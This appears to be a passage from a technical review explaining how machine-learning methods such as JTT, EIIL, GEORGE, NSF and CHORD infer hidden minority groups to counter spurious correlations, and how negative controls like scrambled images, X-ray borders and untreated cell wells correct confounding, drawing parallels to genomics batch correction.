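A genomics analyst without a batch record can still use control genes or replicates. Someone training an image classifier usually has only the images and their class labels. Giving more weight to the 240 mismatched images in Waterbirds would help, but the class labels don't identify them.

Images that don't fit the spurious correlation are minority images, and the rest are majority images. Researchers without group labels try to identify minority images from how a trained network handles them. The network may misclassify them, place them apart from the rest of their class in its internal representation, or take longer to fit them. These signs point to the right images only if the network learns in a certain way, so each method below assumes something about how it learns.

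All of these methods also assume that minority images exist and are few. If there are none, there is nothing to give more weight to, and if they are as common as the others, the background doesn't predict the label. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) faced the first problem in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* when they built versions of Waterbirds with 99% and 100% of the training birds on their usual background. They had to keep 5% of mismatched images in the separate data they used for the correction.

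### Learning from Failure

Two methods popularized the use of one model's mistakes to train another. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) observed that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. For example, a network trained to name colored digits relies on the color, but a network trained to name the color ignores the digit. When the spurious feature is easier, the loss on majority images quickly drops to near zero, while the loss on minority images rises at first and falls only later. Their method, LfF, assumes that the network learns the spurious feature first.

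LfF trains two networks side by side on the same images. The first is supposed to become as biased as possible, so it trains with a generalized cross-entropy loss,

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this turns into −log p, the ordinary cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. The gradient, which determines how strongly an image changes the network, is p^q times the ordinary one. With q at 0.5, an image whose correct class already has a probability of 0.81 keeps 90% of its usual influence, and one whose correct class has a probability of 0.04 keeps 20%. Images that the network finds easy therefore count for more than usual, which reinforces whatever rule it picked up early.

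The second network trains with ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but LfF multiplies the loss for each image by a weight:

W = CE₁ / (CE₁ + CE₂)

CE₁ is the first network's loss on the image and CE₂ is the second's. Suppose the image shows a waterbird in a forest, and the first network gives the correct label a probability of 0.05 while the second gives it 0.5. The losses are 3.00 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.81. For a waterbird on a lake, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.8, the weight is 0.04. The second network therefore trains mainly on images that contradict the first network's rule.

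### Just Train Twice

The weights in LfF change at every step, because both networks are still learning. Liu and colleagues argue that such interleaved updates generally destabilize training. Just Train Twice (JTT) separates the two stages and needs no special loss:

1. Train a first model by standard training, and stop after T passes through the data (epochs).
2. Collect every training example that this model misclassifies. This is the error set.
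3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train the final model on the new set by standard training.

JTT assumes that, when the first model stops training, it has learned the spurious feature but not yet the exceptions to it. The model must stop early because a network trained to the end on Waterbirds classifies every training image correctly, as Sagawa and colleagues found, which would leave the error set empty. If it stops too soon, it makes many mistakes unrelated to the background. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs.

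The right values differ a lot between datasets. Liu and colleagues chose λ = 100 after 60 epochs for Waterbirds and λ = 6 after two epochs for two text datasets. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the model has to recognize blond hair and few of the blond people are men, they chose λ = 50 after one epoch. They picked these values using validation examples that had group labels.

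JTT builds its error set once and keeps it fixed. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the set every 10 or 20 epochs from the final model's mistakes, accuracy on the worst group fell by about ten points or more. They don't fully explain the drop, but they observed that a related method, which concentrates at each step on the examples with the highest current loss, keeps changing its targets. On the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land made up 19% of JTT's error set but only 1% to 10% of that method's targets.

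### A thousand images

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, of which 50 don't fit the spurious correlation. The first model, which classifies by background, gets 40 of these 50 minority images wrong and 20 of the other 950, so the error set contains 60 images. JTT then counts each image in the error set 20 times when training the second model.

The 40 minority images in the error set now count as 800, and the 10 that the model got right still count as 10, for a total of 810. The 20 majority images in the error set count as 400, and the other 930 bring the majority's total to 1,330. The minority's share of the training weight has risen from 5% to 810 / 2,140, or about 38%.

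A larger λ raises the minority's share further, reaching half at λ = 46. The error set's recall, the fraction of minority images that it catches, is 80% here, and its precision, the fraction of its images that belong to the minority, is 67%. However large λ becomes, the minority's share can't exceed that precision, because the other third of the error set consists of majority images.

Liu and colleagues compared the real Waterbirds error set with the true groups and found that it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land (49 of 56). According to their figures, though, more than half of its roughly 257 images were waterbirds on water, where the background agrees with the label. The first model probably missed some of these because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points, so JTT corrects an imbalance between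 the classes as well as one between backgrounds. The figures imply that setting λ to 100 raised images with a mismatched background from 5% of the training weight to about 39%, close to the result in the example.

Now suppose the first model had learned to recognize the birds. It still makes 60 mistakes, mostly on images with wrong labels or with birds that are hard to make out. If the mistakes are unrelated to the background, about 5% of them, or 3 images, belong to the minority.

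| First model relies on | Group | Images | In the error set | Training weight at λ = 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Minority | 50 | 40 | 810 | 38% |
| Background | Majority | 950 | 20 | 1,330 | 62% |
| Bird | Minority | 50 | 3 | 107 | 5% |
| Bird | Majority | 950 | 57 | 2,033 | 95% |

The minority's share stays at 5%. But if 40 of the 60 mistakes are mislabeled images, wrong labels rise from 4% of the images to 37% of the second model's training weight, even though the first model needed no correction. The error set contains 60 images in both cases, so someone would have to look at the images or obtain some group labels to notice the difference.

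Mislabeled images also end up in the error set when the first model does rely on the background. If someone has labeled a sparrow in a forest as a waterbird, the image contradicts the background rule just as a real waterbird in a forest does. The 20 majority images in the first error set could all be mislabeled this way.

Real cases can fall between the two. When Ghaznavi and colleagues weakened the correlation in Waterbirds so that only 70% of the birds appeared on their usual background, high loss no longer helped to find minority images among the misclassified ones, and choosing at random worked better. They suggest that at this weaker correlation, images are often misclassified for reasons other than the background.

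### Turning errors into environments

An environment is a subset of the data, such as the images from one hospital, across which the strength of the spurious correlation varies. Invariant learning is a family of methods that look for features with the same relation to the label in every environment, but somebody has to supply the environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, worked out how to infer them. The condition that invariant learning tries to satisfy is

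E[y | Φ(x), e₁] = E[y | Φ(x), e₂]

where Φ(x) stands for the features that the model computes from image x, y is the label, and e₁ and e₂ are two environments. Among images with the same features, in other words, the proportion of waterbirds should be the same in both environments. The method, EIIL, looks for environments that break this condition as badly as possible:

1. Take a reference model, usually one from standard training, and freeze it.
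2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to e₁ rather than e₂, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's violation as large as possible.
3. Train a new model with invariant learning or group DRO, using the inferred environments in place of recorded ones.

The measure of violation in step 2 comes from an existing method, invariant risk minimization. It is the rate at which an environment's average loss changes when all the model's outputs are multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. This rate is zero if the model suits the environment.

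Creager and colleagues prove that, when the reference model uses only the background, no split of the thousand images violates the condition more than putting the 950 majority images in e₁ and the 50 minority images in e₂. A water background then always appears with a waterbird in e₁ and always with a landbird in e₂. A new model can satisfy the condition if it uses only the bird, but not if it uses the background. On the actual Waterbirds images, EIIL placed most of the two small groups together in one environment. It worked better there when the reference model had not finished training, which is consistent with the early stop in JTT.

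EIIL assumes that the reference model relies on the spurious feature. If the reference model has learned the core feature instead, the inferred environments differ in how well the core feature predicts the label, and training for invariance across them discourages the new model from using that feature. Creager and colleagues saw this failure on colored digits when the reference model had learned shape instead of color.

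More than one split maximizes the violation. Among images with the same background, putting every waterbird in e₁ and every landbird in e₂ also produces the largest possible difference, but this split repeats the class labels and contains no information about the background. For a large collection of online comments, Creager and colleagues replaced the search over probabilities with a faster sorting rule, which put the examples the reference model got right in one environment and those it got wrong in the other. With this rule, EIIL and JTT divide the data in the same way and differ only in how they train on the two parts.

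### Clusters within a class

An error records only whether the model's answer was wrong. The network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for an image just before the final classification step, contains much more. GEORGE, the method that Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, developed, looks for groups there:

1. Train a model by standard training and compute its internal representation of every training image.
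2. Within each class, divide the images into clusters that lie close together.
3. Train a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

GEORGE assumes that the hidden groups form separate clusters in the first model's representation. Sohoni and colleagues argue that this should hold at least partly. The model's prediction depends only on the representation, so if two groups within a class had exactly the same distribution there, the model would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land therefore implies that the representation separates them to some degree. A clustering algorithm may still miss the division, because other differences between the images may be larger.

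Standard clustering algorithms often missed small clusters even when they were well separated, so Sohoni and colleagues first split the data into too many clusters and then filtered out the ones that looked accidental. On Waterbirds, the cluster that best matched the waterbirds on land contained at least 91% of them, but these images could make up as little as 19% of the cluster. The figures for JTT's error set are very similar, and both rough groupings were enough to improve worst-group accuracy.

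Clustering can also reveal a group that nobody had thought of. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, about half of the benign images contain a brightly colored patch, which makes them easy to classify. Most runs of GEORGE also split the benign images without a patch. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. Doctors had found these lesions hard to judge by sight, and the model performed worse on them than it did overall.

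The assumption failed on CelebA, where blond men made up as little as 14% of the cluster that best matched them. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the representation of a different network, trained on a large general collection of images, that share rose to 93%, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 54% to 87%. But the same substitution made the results worse on the other datasets. The network that best exposes a hidden group varies from case to case, and the researchers left choosing one automatically to later research.

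### Images that lie nearer another class

More recent methods replace general clustering with a simpler rule. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced NSF, short for "neutralizing spurious features". NSF computes the average representation, or centroid, of each class and flags every image that lies closer to another class's centroid than to its own. It assumes that the spurious feature is strong enough to place minority images closer to the wrong class's centroid.

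Suppose the representation has two numbers. The first is +2 for a water background and −2 for land, and the second is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. With 95% of the birds on their usual background, the average waterbird is at (1.8, 1) and the average landbird at (−1.8, −1). A waterbird on land is at (−2, 1). Its squared distance is 14.4 from the waterbird average but 4.0 from the landbird average, so NSF flags it. A waterbird on water is at (2, 1), close to the waterbird average.

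If the background contributes ±B instead of ±2, and a proportion ρ of each class appears on its usual background, then the rule separates the groups perfectly when

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

At ρ = 0.95, B has to exceed 1.05, so the background needs to be only slightly stronger than the bird. At ρ = 0.7, B has to exceed 1.58. Li and colleagues prove this for a simplified model of the data, which also includes random noise in other features, and acknowledge that weaker biases may limit the method.

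After flagging images, NSF takes three more steps:

1. In each class, average the flagged images and the unflagged images separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages. In the example, the midpoint for waterbirds is (0, 1), where the background has canceled out.
2. Learn how much to shrink each feature so that every image moves toward the midpoint of its class. In the example, the background feature shrinks to zero and the bird feature stays as it is.
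3. Retrain the final classification step on the adjusted representation, drawing equally from unflagged images and from flagged images that the adjustment has moved back to their own class.

The rest of the network doesn't change, so the correction takes seconds. NSF is also closer to the genomic methods than any other method in this section, because the two parts of a class play the same role as the pseudo-replicates in PRPS. Both parts share the same class, so NSF treats any difference between their averages as unwanted. This can make it overcorrect: if the flagged waterbirds also tend to be small or partly hidden, NSF will shrink features that describe the bird.

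### CHORD

A year later, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, objected to both main sources of evidence. Errors and losses mix the effect of the spurious feature with label noise and with the difficulty of the task, and a single representation may blur the spurious feature together with other differences. A feature that is hard to see in one network's representation may be clearer in another's, as GEORGE had already found on CelebA. Their method, CHORD, therefore collects proposals from several networks and tests each one in the network that needs correcting, the target:

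1. Pass the images through several other networks that had different kinds of training. For most image tasks there are six.
2. In each network's representation, split every class using the centroid rule from NSF. Do the same in the target's own representation, and in some cases in a rescaled version of it that makes small differences more prominent.
3. For each split, learn an adjustment to the target's representation that shrinks the differences between the two parts of each class.
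4. Keep an image as a likely minority example if the target's representation places it nearer another class and the adjustment moves it back to its own.
5. Give each image a weight that depends on how many splits support it, with every split having the same total weight. Retrain the target's final classification step on batches that are half likely minority examples, drawn by weight, and half majority examples.

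A split assigns each image to one of two parts, so a split made with one network can be used with another even though their features have nothing in common. The split can even come from text. Li and colleagues had a model caption the CelebA photographs, then split the images according to a language model's representation of the captions. This improved worst-group accuracy by 1.5 points.

Further experiments on CelebA tested whether the extra networks and the check in step 4 both contribute. Replacing all six networks' splits with random ones of the same size lowered worst-group accuracy from 89% to 75%. With one extra network and a completely random split, accuracy was 83% with the check and 77% without it, so the check removes much of the harm of a bad proposal.

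CHORD assumes that the target network has learned the core feature well enough for a new final step to use it. It also assumes that minority images lie closer to another class than to their own in the target's representation. The other networks can sort through these candidates, but they can't add an image that the target places with the image's own class. In this respect, CHORD depends on the target's representation as much as NSF does.

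The NSF theorem also cannot explain why CHORD's centroid rule finds useful images in Waterbirds. CHORD computes its centroids on the validation images, without using their group labels. As Liu and colleagues describe, the Waterbirds validation images of each class are evenly divided between the two backgrounds. This makes ρ equal to 0.5, so the theorem's condition (2ρ − 1)B² > 1 cannot hold for any B. The even split also gives the method a far larger share of minority images than the 5% in the training set.

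### Losses over the course of training

JTT looks at the first model at a single moment, and its results depend on choosing the right one. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use the whole history of training instead. They build on research into memorization, which found that an example's average loss over all epochs indicates how far a network has to memorize it individually instead of fitting it with a general rule. In Waterbirds this score mostly reflects the background, so they compute one score for the spurious feature and another for the core feature:

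1. Train a first model that concentrates on easy images. After each epoch, give every image the weight exp(−loss / median loss). An image with a loss of zero has a weight of 1, one at the median has 0.37, and one at three times the median has 0.05.
2. Freeze the first model and train a second one. During this training, add the logarithms of the first model's probabilities to the second model's outputs before computing the loss.
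3. Average each image's loss over the epochs, separately for the two models. The first average measures how hard the spurious feature is to learn, and the second does the same for the core feature.
4. Sort the images into two clusters according to their losses in the first model, and select the cluster with high losses, which should contain the minority images. If it exceeds the space available, choose from it at random.
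5. Fill any remaining places from the other cluster, using the core-feature scores.
6. Train an ordinary model on the selected images alone.

The addition in step 2 stops the second model from learning the background again. Suppose the first model sees a waterbird in a forest and gives landbird a probability of 0.95 and waterbird 0.05. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 2.9, so the second model has to favor waterbird by 2.9 to bring the combined prediction to an even chance, and it can only do that by using the bird. For a waterbird on a lake, the first model has already supplied the right answer, so the second model has little left to learn.

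Step 5 depends on the size of the selection. Images with an easy background and a hard-to-recognize bird lead a network to rely on the background, so the method leaves them out of a large selection. In a small selection, keeping only the easiest birds would reduce variety, so the method draws evenly from easy and hard ones. Fazla and Hashemi mostly used 10% of the data, which is about 480 images for Waterbirds.

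Like LfF, the method assumes that a network learns the spurious feature first. Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition for this in an idealized model of very wide networks:

(2ρ − 1) × strength of the spurious feature > strength of the core feature

When it holds, for a period early in training, the expected loss is below log 2 for every majority image and above log 2 for every minority image. An even guess between two classes gives a loss of log 2, about 0.69, so the first model then does better than guessing on majority images and worse on minority images, however easy or hard the bird is to recognize.

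This condition has the same form as the one for NSF, although one proof concerns the speed of learning and the other concerns distances between images. The factor 2ρ − 1 is the α of the linear model, which is 0.9 for Waterbirds. Both conditions therefore require the false effect of the background to be larger than the true effect of the bird. Inferring groups from a network works best when confounding is severe, whereas picking control genes from the data in genomics works best when it is mild. A moderate bias is harder to detect from a network but may still lower accuracy on some group.

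Using the whole loss history doesn't solve the problem of wrong labels. A mislabeled majority image can keep a high loss in the first model throughout training. It would then end up in the high-loss cluster, and the method selects from that cluster without further checks.

### Retraining only the last layer

NSF and CHORD leave most of the network unchanged because earlier work found that a network trained in the standard way learns core features as well as spurious ones, even when the spurious ones correlate strongly with the label. The network relies on the spurious features largely because of how its last layer combines all the features into a prediction. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) therefore retrains only this layer, on data with equal numbers of examples from every group. Assembling that data requires group labels, which later methods try to do without.

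One of these, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), gives more weight to images whose correct class has a low probability under the first model. Ghaznavi and colleagues point out that AFR doesn't account for the size of the minority group, so the majority can still outweigh a very small one. Their own method, LFR, retrains the last layer on equal numbers of misclassified and correctly classified images from each class. It first trains the network on 80% of the data and applies it to the remaining 20%. From that 20%, it selects the misclassified images with the highest losses and the correctly classified images with the lowest.

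LFR assumes that images with very high losses belong to the minority and those with very low losses to the majority. But mislabeled images can also have very high losses, and Ghaznavi and colleagues noticed wrong labels in CelebA.

Two methods from 2025 use a model's errors to identify features rather than images. In *NeuronTune*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) compare how active each feature is in the images of a class that the model gets wrong and in those it gets right. If the median is higher among the wrong ones, they assume the feature is spurious, set it to zero and retrain the last layer. Among waterbirds, for example, a feature that responds to trees would be active mainly in the images that the model mistakes for landbirds.

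The same researchers' other method, *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025), starts from images of different classes that get the same prediction. If a model labels both a gull on a lake and a sparrow on a lake as waterbirds, the two images probably share whatever led to that prediction. The method searches the model's internal representation for a small set of directions that is enough to produce the shared prediction. It then retrains the last layer so that it classifies the images correctly but can no longer do so from those directions alone. The method uses images that the model did not see in training, because the model may have memorized its training images and make too few mistakes on them to be informative.

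ShortcutProbe assumes that any feature that leads a model to give images of different classes the same prediction is irrelevant to the class. This holds for the gull and the sparrow, which have only the lake in common. But it fails if the model mistakes a landbird for a duck because the bird is shaped like one, and retraining would then discourage the model from using the bird's shape.

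## Machine-learning methods that use negative controls

JTT, NSF and similar methods depend on a guess about how a network learns, and they fail if the first model has learned the bird's shape instead of the background. A researcher can often use knowledge of the task instead of that guess. Someone training a bird classifier may not suspect that the background is a confounder, but they know that birds can be recognized by their shape and that the edge of a photograph rarely shows much of the bird. They can use this knowledge to make a negative control from the images, much as a biologist picks genes that cannot respond to a drug.

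### Scrambled images and sentences

In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) cut each image into small square patches and shuffle them. With patches 14 pixels wide, a Waterbirds image becomes 256 pieces, which can still show ripples or leaves but no longer show the bird's outline. They then train a first model to classify the bird from the shuffled image. If the model does better than chance, it must be using something that survived the shuffling, which in Waterbirds is mostly the background.

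They call this a semantic corruption because it is meant to destroy the core features (the "semantics") and keep the spurious ones (the "nuisances"). In one of their constructed examples, shuffling does this perfectly. Each input is three numbers of equal size, one with the opposite sign to the other two, and the label is the position of the odd one out. The input (−5, 5, 5) has label 1 and (5, 5, −5) has label 3. The size of the numbers is the spurious feature, which is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere. Shuffling the numbers hides where the odd one was but leaves their size at 5.

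Word order in text corresponds to shape in images. Puli and colleagues studied natural language inference, in which a model is given two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second. "The dog chased the cat" does not imply "the cat chased the dog", but a model given the words in random order cannot tell the two sentences apart. It may still rely on which words appear, for example by treating any negation word as a sign of contradiction. The researchers shuffled single words or runs of up to four words. They also tried deleting the first sentence and, for images, masking the middle, filtering out the lowest frequencies, and blanking out the brightest pixels.

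The second model trains on the original images. One way to use the first model is to give each image the weight

weight = p(y) / p(y | scrambled image)

where p(y) is the overall share of the image's class and the denominator is the first model's probability for that class. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, and 90% of each class appears on its usual background. For a waterbird in a forest, the first model should give waterbird a probability of about 0.1, so the weight is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. For a waterbird on a lake, it is 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56. There are nine times as many waterbirds on lakes, so the two groups have the same total weight and the background no longer predicts the label.

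A model trained on scrambled inputs can also serve as the first model in other methods. In JTT, the examples it misclassifies form the error set. Product of experts adds its log-probabilities to the second model's, as Fazla and Hashemi's method does. Debiased focal loss multiplies the second model's loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the first model's probability for the correct class. With γ at 2, an example keeps 1% of its loss if p is 0.9 and 64% if p is 0.2.

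Puli and colleagues compared these versions with the same methods supplied with the true spurious feature, such as a record of each background. Their test accuracies were:

| Task and method | Standard training | True spurious feature | Scrambled input | Masked middle or deleted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, weighting | 68.0% | 87.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Enlarged hearts in X-rays, weighting | 65.3% | 81.7% | 77.0% | 78.7% |
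| Sentence pairs, product of experts | 63.6% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| Sentence pairs, debiased focal loss | 63.6% | 69.3% | 68.4% | 65.2% |

The test set for the two image tasks reversed the correlation, so that 90% of waterbirds appeared on land. The sentence pairs came from HANS, a test set designed to expose models that rely on the overlap between two sentences. On Waterbirds, scrambling recovered nearly all the accuracy that background labels would have given.

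JTT's worst-group accuracy rose from 86.5% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 71.3% to 74.3% on sentence pairs. Puli and colleagues' explanation is that JTT's usual first model relies partly on core features, so JTT also gives extra weight to examples where those features mislead.

Some of the gain on Waterbirds didn't depend on choosing the corruption carefully, since adding random noise to the images instead of scrambling them gave 82.0%. But with JTT, noise gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.0%, no better than the 72.0% of standard training. Scrambling also didn't remove the need for group labels, because Puli and colleagues used validation images with group labels to choose JTT's settings, including the patch size. They tuned the two methods for HANS on 1,000 other HANS examples.

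### The edges of an X-ray

Sometimes part of the input can serve as a negative control. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the border of chest X-rays to train a pneumonia classifier. The border shows no lung, so it contains no sign of pneumonia, but the scanner affects the whole image. To make the confounding severe, they took 90% of the training images with pneumonia from one collection and 90% of the healthy ones from another, then reversed the proportions in the test set.

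Standard training reached 37% accuracy on the test images, below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 61% when a first model was trained on the border alone, a strip four pixels wide around each 32-by-32 image, and the training images were then weighted by the formula above. On Waterbirds, using the outermost 14 pixels on each side as the control raised accuracy from 66% to 83%, compared with 90% for a model trained on images without the correlation.

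The border is evidence of how the scanner affected the rest of the image, just as control genes in RUV-2 are evidence of how a batch affected the other genes. It can even reflect factors that a hospital label would miss, such as different scanners in two departments of one hospital. Cropping off the border wouldn't remove the scanner's effect, because the scanner also changes how the lungs look in the image.

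The border has 448 pixels. Grouping images by the exact values of those pixels would leave most groups with a single image, so group DRO could not use the border directly. The first model avoids this problem by reducing the border to one probability.

An accuracy of 61% is still poor for a choice between two answers. In their later work on corruptions, Puli and colleagues switched from detecting pneumonia to detecting enlarged hearts, because pneumonia detection performed badly even when the method had the true spurious feature.

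### Untreated cells

Laboratories looking for new drugs photograph cells exposed to thousands of compounds. The cells grow in small wells on plates, and some wells on every plate receive only the solvent that carries the compounds. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and researchers look for compounds that produce similar embeddings. The batch, the plate and the position of the well also affect the embedding.

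Ando, McLean and Berndl (2017), in *Improving Phenotypic Measurements in High-Content Imaging Screens*, used the untreated wells to correct the embeddings of a network trained on consumer photographs. Their method is typical variation normalization (TVN):

1. Compute the principal components of the untreated cells' embeddings, and keep all of them.
2. Shift and scale each component so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 among the untreated cells. This is known as whitening or sphering.
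3. Apply the same transformation to the treated cells.
4. Within each batch, measure how the components vary together among the untreated cells. Transform all the batch's cells so that this pattern matches the one for untreated cells in the whole experiment.

Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 10 among untreated cells, mostly because of batch effects, and another has a standard deviation of 0.5. A drug shifts the first by 5 and the second by 2. After step 3, the shifts are 0.5 and 4, so a change that untreated cells rarely show now counts for much more than one they often show. Whitening shrinks the directions in which untreated cells vary most, whereas RUV-III would estimate the batch effect and subtract it. Whitening needs no record of the batches, although step 4 does.

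Ando and colleagues tested TVN on breast cancer cells treated with 38 compounds, each with one of 12 known mechanisms. They matched every treatment to the most similar one that used a different compound, and counted how often the two shared a mechanism. TVN scored 96%, and an earlier method based on factor analysis scored 94%. When they also excluded matches from the same batch, TVN scored 95% and the earlier method only 77%, which suggests that batch effects had inflated the earlier method's first score. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of TVN, because the two methods also started from different image features.

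They then checked for bias by replacing the data for each treatment with data from an untreated well in the same row and repeating the matching. These cells had received no drug, so matches should have been correct only by chance, or 9% of the time. They were correct 11% of the time with TVN, 16% with factor analysis, and 23% with a simple average of the features.

The batch effects were concentrated in the largest components. Ando and colleagues could discard these until only 20% to 30% of the variation remained and still score above 90%. Doing this in expression data would risk discarding the treatment effect, but these components came from untreated cells.

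Ando and colleagues concede that "we cannot remove nuisance variation". Even after TVN, the untreated cells on individual plates were far from the average of all untreated cells. *Correcting Nuisance Variation using Wasserstein Distance* (2017) adds another correction after TVN for this kind of variation.

Researchers still use untreated wells in this way. *Improving Molecular-Morphology Contrastive Pretraining using Deep-Learning-based Morphology Profiles* (2026) uses a transformation like the one in step 4 to align data from different laboratories. Without this alignment, the embeddings mainly reflected which laboratory the data came from.

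### The same cells in every run

A laboratory can also measure identical control cells in every run, so that any difference between their readings has to come from the runs. Amodio, van Dijk and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Sample Extrapolation with Neuron Editing*, used such controls to compare cells from two people with dengue. Each person's cells had gone through the machine, which measures 35 proteins per cell, in a separate run. Their correction works inside a neural network:

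1. Train an autoencoder on all the cells. This is a network that compresses each cell's measurements into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the original measurements from them. Freeze it after training.
2. For every neuron in one internal layer, record the percentiles of its activity among the control cells, separately for run 1 and run 2.
3. For each cell in the first person's sample, find where each neuron's activity falls among the percentiles for run 1. Replace it with the value at the same position in run 2.
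4. Pass the edited values through the rest of the network to obtain corrected measurements.

Suppose the 50th and 51st percentiles of a neuron's activity are 2.0 and 2.2 in run 1, and 4.0 and 4.4 in run 2. An activity of 2.1 in run 1 is halfway between the two percentiles, so it becomes 4.2, which is halfway between them in run 2.

The control cells showed that run 1 had given falsely low readings for interferon gamma, an immune protein, but not for another protein, CCR6, so the first person's high CCR6 was real. Neuron editing corrected the interferon readings and preserved the difference in CCR6. Amodio and colleagues also trained generative adversarial networks to turn control cells from run 1 into control cells from run 2. The training data contained no cells with high CCR6, and the networks removed the real difference in CCR6 along with the false one in interferon.

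This evidence comes from one pair of samples. Amodio and colleagues also checked that the sample had shifted in the same way as the controls across all 35 proteins, but the method is designed to produce that result. It assumes that each neuron represents the same thing in the sample as in the controls, and agreement between the shifts cannot confirm that assumption.

Other methods use repeated treatments during training. Serrano, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling*, describe networks that learn to give similar representations to images of the same treatment from different batches. One such method, CWA-MSN, aligns cells across wells and plates without explicit batch labels, according to *MorphoCLIP* (2026). CWA-MSN can't learn about differences between plates from a compound tested on only one plate.

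### When somebody recorded the batches

Arevalo, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating batch correction methods for image-based cell profiling*, describe whitening as the most used batch correction for features already extracted from cell images. Of the ten methods they compared, it was the only one that didn't need batch labels. Two methods that use labels, Harmony and Seurat RPCA, ranked among the top three in all five scenarios. Harmony repeatedly groups similar cell profiles from different batches and corrects the differences within each group. Serrano and colleagues note in their review that none of the ten methods was adequate when there were many compounds and several types of microscope. *Same Encoder, Different Winner* (2026) combines the two kinds of information by whitening the data using control wells and then applying Harmony, which uses batch labels.

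Labels can also guide how the network itself is trained. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations*, Makino, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish 5,050 genetic changes using 26 million cell images from 34 wells. They added a penalty based on how closely each image matched images from its own well and images from the other wells. The resulting representation was better than those from other methods for predicting which genes belong to the same protein complex, and worse for predicting the well.

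Even with labels, someone has to decide how much of the variation between batches is unwanted. Makino and colleagues warn that information tied to an environment isn't necessarily spurious. When they chose the penalty strength by ordinary validation accuracy on two other tasks, the best value was zero, which means no correction.

A batch label also contains less information than a control. In the laboratory that runs its treated samples on Day 1 and its untreated ones on Day 2, knowing the day doesn't help separate the drug's effect from the day's. Running a few untreated samples on both days would help, because the difference between the Day 1 and Day 2 untreated samples is the effect of the day.

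### What a control must respond to

The border of an X-ray and a scrambled image are control measurements, like control genes. They exist for every sample and give evidence of the hidden factor's value in that sample (Z). Untreated wells are control samples, like replicates, and show how the hidden factor affects each measurement (Γ).

| Control in machine learning | Closest counterpart in genomics |
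|---|---|
| Border of an image | Control gene |
| Scrambled image or sentence | Control gene with a known response, which the analyst subtracts first |
| Untreated wells | Replicates |
| Identical control cells in every run | Replicates spread across batches, as in RUV-III |
| Cells with the same treatment in different batches | Pseudo-replicates, as in PRPS |

Each of these controls must be unaffected by the target (the label or treatment of interest) but affected by the same unwanted factor as the rest of the data.

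Puli and colleagues state both conditions precisely for corrupted inputs. First, the corrupted input must add no information about the core features once the spurious feature is known. Second, the spurious feature must not improve the prediction of the label when the corrupted input is already available. They prove that if both conditions hold, weighting by the first model has the same effect as weighting by a record of the spurious feature. Nobody can test whether the conditions hold without such a record.

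A small beak violates the first condition because it can fit inside a single patch and survive the scrambling. The first model then learns to use the beak, and the weights discourage the second model from using it. A control gene causes the same overcorrection when it responds to the drug, and single words in a sentence can cause it too.

Untreated cells can also violate the first condition. Serrano and colleagues write that whitening relies on wells "assumed to represent purely technical variability", but Ando and colleagues acknowledge that untreated cells also vary for biological reasons. For example, some are about to divide and others are not. If these differences account for much of the variation among untreated cells, whitening shrinks them, along with the effect of a drug that stops cells from dividing.

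The second condition fails when the corruption destroys the spurious feature. Puli and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cows and penguins trained on photographs in which dogs often appear beside the cows. The dog is a spurious feature, but scrambling the patches destroys its shape along with the cow's. The first model can't learn to use the dog, so its probabilities don't help stop the second model from using it.

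The sentence experiments include a real case where deletion removes the confounder. HANS tests whether models rely on the overlap between two sentences, and deleting one sentence removes that overlap. Deletion improved accuracy by only 0.9 and 1.6 points, compared with 3.1 and 4.8 for shuffling (see the table of results).

For cell images, well position can violate the second condition. If a laboratory always puts a certain drug in a corner well and never puts untreated cells there, researchers can't use the untreated cells to measure the corner's effect. Replicates of the drug will then look alike partly because they were all in the same corner. *A Decade in a Systematic Review* reports that whitening raised one measure of replicate agreement from 18–37% to over 80%, but warns that plate layout may have confounded the result.

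Breaking the first condition is usually worse, because a corruption that preserves core features can make the second model worse than standard training would. A corruption that destroys everything reduces the first model to chance accuracy, so every image in a balanced dataset gets a weight of 1 and the second model trains as usual.

### Where the linear model breaks down

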